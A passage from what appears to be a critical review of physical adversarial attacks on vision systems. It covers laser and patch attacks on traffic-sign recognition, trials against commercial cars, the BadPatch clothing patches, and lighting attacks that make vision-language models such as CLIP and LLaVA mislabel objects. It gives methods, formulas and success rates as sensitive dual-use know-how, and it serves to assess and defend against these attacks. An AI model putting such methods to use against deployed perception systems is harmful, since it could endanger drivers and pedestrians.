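The headline success rate is 91.9% at 50 metres, from tests with a real car moving at 5 kilometres per hour. Liu and colleagues filmed about 300 frames per test and counted only the best 50 in a row. With the best 150, the average is about 71%. The 91.9% figure also excludes attempts to make one object be recognised as another, which were less successful.

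The 50 metres is the distance between the laser and the car, and the patch has to be much closer. In a test with a stationary car, the patch had almost no effect when it was more than 12 metres from the camera. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers that distance in less than a second.

At that speed, Liu and colleagues still hid the sign in 84% of frames and created a false one in 52%. These results may come from unusually good runs. At 20 kilometres per hour, they report hiding the sign in all 75 frames, but the laser hit the camera only 65.3% of the time in a separate aiming test at the same speed.

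Unlike Hu and colleagues, they measured the light level. Across three conditions from 119 to 2,237 lux, hiding attacks succeeded 98.7% of the time and creating attacks 62.1%. The brightest condition, which they call daytime, is closer to a dull overcast day than to direct sun, which can exceed 50,000 lux.

Training against L-HAWK had a greater drawback than training against AdvLB. It cut the attack's success rate from 94.4% to 41.6%, but it also lowered the detector's accuracy score on ordinary images from 45.4 to 34.5. Existing patch detectors caught at least 99% of active patches but fewer than 5% of inactive ones, so they can't reliably find a patch before the laser activates it. Liu and colleagues also consider these detectors too slow for a moving car. They propose that cameras expose their rows in random order, which would scatter the stripe across the image, but they report no test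 of this.

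## Later tests and later work, 2023 to 2026: naturalness, commercial cars and newer models

In the 2020 study by Duan and colleagues, people called 80.7% of AdvCam's images natural. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this claim independently in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023).

They first surveyed 48 physical-world attacks. Twenty of the papers called their attack natural or stealthy, but 11 of them had no experiment to support this, and only five had asked people to judge it. AdvCam's claim was already better supported than most.

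### How natural AdvCam looks on a car

Li and colleagues made their pictures in CARLA, the driving simulator that Sun and colleagues later used for lasers. Each picture shows a car that is clean, ordinarily painted, or covered in a pattern from one of five attacks: CAMOU, MeshAdv, AdvCam, UPC and DAS. They rendered all seven versions against two backgrounds, in two levels of light, from eight heights and four sides, and at three distances:

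$$7 \times 2 \times 2 \times 8 \times 4 \times 3 = 2{,}688$$

They showed these images to 126 participants, each of whom rated 320. Participants looked at each image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then rated the image's naturalness from 1 to 5.

The clean cars averaged 3.93, while MeshAdv, the most natural of the five attacks, averaged 2.77. AdvCam ranked below UPC overall, so its average must have been lower than 2.77. Even the clean cars scored well below 5, which shows why the 2020 study needed unaltered photographs for comparison.

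The ranking depended on the camera's position. AdvCam looked more natural than UPC from two of the four sides and from 10 metres away, the reverse of their overall order. Viewing conditions changed ratings by up to 35%, and cars looked more natural from further away and in brighter light.

This counts against AdvCam, but Li and colleagues tested simulated vehicles, not the stained road signs from 2020. They had to reproduce the attack themselves, using a Pikachu picture they found online because the original wasn't available. Duan and colleagues had put their Pikachu on a jersey, where people expect a logo, so it was much better disguised than a cartoon on a car door.

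When Li and colleagues replaced Pikachu with a cat, the most natural of the ten pictures they tried, AdvCam's rating rose by only 6% and stayed below 2.94. They also found in a separate user study that the relation between picture and vehicle affects naturalness, which is the principle AdvCam relies on. These results probably mean that AdvCam's optimisation doesn't make a pattern look natural by itself, and that a well-chosen style might still do much better than a cartoon.

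### Comparisons with later attacks

Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, used AdvCam as a baseline for printed patches. They tried to make a classifier mislabel a computer mouse by using a picture of a green apple, and a backpack by using a picture of a cat. They judged AdvCam's patches noisier than their own. But their version of AdvCam used only the content, smoothness and adversarial losses. It left out the style loss, which provides most of the camouflage, so the comparison is weak evidence about the method as published.

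Two 2025 papers that might have been expected to test AdvCam do not. In *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Chou and colleagues compare their attack with four others. They do not test AdvLB, though they rate it in an overview as stealthy but weak in transfer and robustness. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues mention AdvCam and AdvLB as earlier work, but run their comparisons against PGD, the adversarial patch and an attack that uses shadows.

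Ji and colleagues reuse parts of AdvCam's method. Their attack prints a narrow ring around the edge of a traffic sign. A Gram-matrix loss matches the ring to the sign's own texture, and a second loss, much like AdvCam's, keeps it smooth. A program that divides pictures into objects finds the edge automatically, which is the kind of automation Duan and colleagues had hoped for in 2020.

In photographs of signs printed on A4 paper, the ring fooled the model it was built on 78.3% of the time and three other models 43% to 52% of the time. The camera was never more than 1.5 metres away, so these results are little evidence of how well the ring would work on a car approaching a full-sized sign.

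Both 2025 papers measure stealthiness with software instead of asking people. Both use SSIM, which scores how much of an image's structure survives the attack, and Wang and colleagues also use LPIPS, which compares two images using a neural network's internal features. Li and colleagues had checked both scores against their participants' ratings. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement about the ranking and 0 means none, SSIM reached 0.46 and LPIPS 0.11. A good SSIM score is therefore weak evidence that a person wouldn't notice the attack.

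### Attacks on commercial cars

The other big claim about these attacks is that they endanger self-driving cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on cars that people can buy. They used four recent models from a list of five (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), but did not say which four.

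They concentrated on hiding attacks, which are meant to stop a car from recognising a sign. They reproduced the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues (RP2) and two later methods, SIB and FTE. Since the cars' software is secret, they built each attack separately on two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. One car could recognise both stop signs and speed limit signs, and the other three could recognise only one of the two, which made five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, that gave 30 combinations, and they ran each one three times.

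Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time. The other two, both against the stop sign on the same car, worked every time. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. FTE had the highest reported rate beforehand, 89.8%, and its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car, but it failed on all four cars.

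Wang and colleagues did not test AdvCam or AdvLB. They chose sticker and poster attacks that had already transferred to unfamiliar models in physical tests. AdvCam and AdvLB had no comparable record, so there is little reason to expect they would have done better.

The tests took place at 5 miles per hour on a rooftop car park, in sunlight of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Three runs are too few to tell a useless attack from a mediocre one, because an attack that works 30% of the time would still fail all three about a third of the time. But mediocre attacks would be very unlikely to fail in all 84 runs, so the overall result seems reliable for these attacks and cars.

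#### What the cars remember

One reason may be that many cars store the signs they detect. To test this, Wang and colleagues displayed a sign in front of a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign, because they had stored its type and location until they passed it.

A hiding attack on such a car fails if the car reads the sign correctly even once. An attack that makes the car see a false sign has an advantage because it needs to work only once.

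Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car gets ten independent chances to read a sign. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time on each chance succeeds overall only about 35% of the time. A false sign that registers just 10% of the time on each chance gets into the car's memory about 65% of the time:

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35 \qquad 1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

Successive camera frames aren't independent, but the effect is also large in practice. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

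This weakens the case for AdvLB as a threat in particular, because a brief beam can't hide a stop sign that the car has already detected or will detect a second later. The attacker would have to keep the laser on the sign during the whole approach. AdvCam's tree-bark trial, in which a classifier reported a street sign that wasn't there, is more worrying for a car with a memory.

But sign memory alone can't explain why attacks failed, since the one car without it resisted every attack and both successful attacks fooled the same car, which had it. Poor transfer to unknown software probably explains much of the rest.

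Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They count all sales of the five brands, and so assume that every model of a brand behaves like the one on the list.

### BadPatch: Ma's return to the problem

Four years after AdvCam, Ma Xingjun worked on disguised patterns again, with Wang Zhixiang and Jiang Yu-Gang, also at Fudan University. They designed clothing patches that hide the wearer from a detector (*BadPatch*, Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2024). AdvCam's jersey trial had the same purpose but fooled only a classifier.

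BadPatch doesn't build on AdvCam's style transfer. It uses Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which makes pictures by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. The attacker picks a picture, and the program works backwards from it to a half-noisy code from which the model can rebuild the picture almost exactly. The program then changes the code slightly, has the model rebuild the picture, pastes the result onto people in photographs, and measures how confidently a detector still finds them. It repeats this many times, each time updating the total change $\delta$ to the code:

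$$\delta_t = \mathrm{Proj}_\infty(\delta_{t-1} + \Delta\delta,\; 0,\; \epsilon)$$

Here $\Delta\delta$ is the new step, and the projection brings the total change back within the limit $\epsilon$. PGD takes steps and limits the total change in the same way, but it changes the colours instead of the code. A small change to the code can alter many pixels by a lot, but the result still tends to look like a picture because the diffusion model generates it. AdvCam used the style loss for this purpose.

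Wang and colleagues start from a half-noisy code and run only the last 25 of the 50 steps, because when they started from full noise and ran all 50, small changes built up and the picture lost its subject.

They measured success by pasting patches onto 288 test photographs of people. The table gives the share of attempts in which the detector missed its target, for patches built on that same detector. For comparison, it includes the original picture before any optimisation and a plain grey patch:

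| Detector | BadPatch | Original picture | Grey patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | 86.1% | 38.1% | 25.2% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 79.1% | 36.9% | 30.0% |
| YOLOv5s | 69.9% | 35.0% | 15.5% |
| YOLOv12s | 63.7% | 17.4% | 12.3% |
| DETR | 46.5% | 33.6% | 34.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 38.5% | 23.3% | 17.3% |

Against DETR, a plain grey control patch gets 34.4% just by covering part of the person, so the optimisation adds only about 12 points. It adds far more against the small YOLO models.

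BadPatch is also only 0.2 points ahead of NPAP, an earlier natural-looking patch that reached 78.9% on YOLOv4-tiny. That difference is too small to be meaningful on 288 photographs. On three other sets of photographs, the lead was 2.5 to 3.9 points, which is more convincing but still modest.

Wang and colleagues used AI models, not human raters, to judge how natural the patches look. GPT-4o described the original picture, and CLIP scored how well the patch still matched the description. By this measure, there is still a trade-off between naturalness and attack success. A second round of optimisation raised the success rate on YOLOv5s from 65.6% to 69.9% but lowered the match from 73.2% to 60.0%. The success rates in the table are for patches after the second round.

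For a physical test, they printed nine designs on T-shirts and photographed 20 volunteers in places such as a cafeteria, a subway station and a shopping mall. The resulting dataset, AdvT-shirt-1K, has 1,131 images of single people and groups, with every person and patch marked. They tested the shirts against one detector, YOLOv5s, and published a curve instead of a success rate. The dataset may prove more useful than the attack, since people building defences rarely have this many photographs of real adversarial clothing.

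### Lighting attacks on vision-language models

Lighting attacks now also target vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Some, such as CLIP, score how well a picture matches each of several labels. Others, such as LLaVA, answer questions about a picture.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, attack these models by changing the light in the whole scene. Their method, ITA, places three simulated lamps, each with a position $(x_i, y_i)$, a brightness $I_i$ and a radius $r_i$. The light at a point $z$ is the sum

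$$F(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} I_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|z-(x_i,y_i)\|^2}{2r_i^2}\right)$$

A relighting program redraws the photograph under this light, and an evolutionary search moves the lamps to minimize the probability the model assigns to the correct label.

Zhao and colleagues use a single coloured triangle of light in their attack, MSLA. Nine numbers describe it: two for its position, one for its size, three for its colour and three for its corners. They tested it on the same 300 photographs as ITA, so the results are directly comparable. The table shows the percentage of correct labels for the four versions of CLIP, and of correct answers, as judged by GPT-4, for the other models:

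| Model | No attack | ITA | MSLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 46 | 29 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 64 | 23 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 84 | 36 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 51 | 11 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68 | 48 | 24 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 64 | 43 | 26 |
| OpenFlamingo | 45 | 19 | 3 |
| BLIP-2 (ViT-L) | 63 | 38 | 6 |
| BLIP-2 (ViT-G) | 54 | 33 | 10 |
| InstructBLIP | 68 | 44 | 15 |

These are big drops, but all ten are open models from 2021 to 2024, and the six that answer questions have only 3 to 7 billion parameters. Neither paper tests a leading commercial model, so the figures are weak evidence of how the systems people mostly use in late 2026 would perform.

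The attack was also easier than the lower half of the table suggests. The attackers optimised the light against an image encoder, the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers, and then tested the same pictures on larger models built on that type of encoder. This is closer to a grey-box attack, where the attacker knows part of the system, than to an attack on an unknown system.

Some of ITA's effect does not come from the search. When Liu and colleagues placed the lamps at random, OpenCLIP's accuracy still fell from 97% to 71%, about half of the full drop. Either unusual light is hard for these models or the relighting program damages the pictures. GPT-4o's naturalness ratings are weak evidence of damage, since they fell from 3.65 out of 4 for the originals to about 2.1 for the attacked images.

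Patterns in the image can mislead such models too. Wang, Chou and colleagues gave 100 of their adversarial images to MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA and asked what class each image showed. MiniGPT-4's answer contained the attacker's chosen class 36% of the time, and LLaVA's did 32% of the time. Adding the class or a related term to the question raised these rates to 57% and 50%, but a question worded that way partly reveals the answer.

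Only Zhao and colleagues tried real light on these models, using a torch with a sheet of coloured plastic and a paper cutout. They filmed household objects for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod. Under the triangle of light, models classified a backpack as a vase and a computer mouse as a remote control. These are examples of successful attacks; the percentages in the table all come from edited image files.

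The two kinds of test gave different results about which models are vulnerable. OpenAI's CLIP did worst on the edited files but was one of the harder models to fool with the torch. One possible reason is that MSLA seems to simulate its light as a half-transparent coloured triangle laid over the picture. Such a layer can darken a bright pixel, which a torch can't do.
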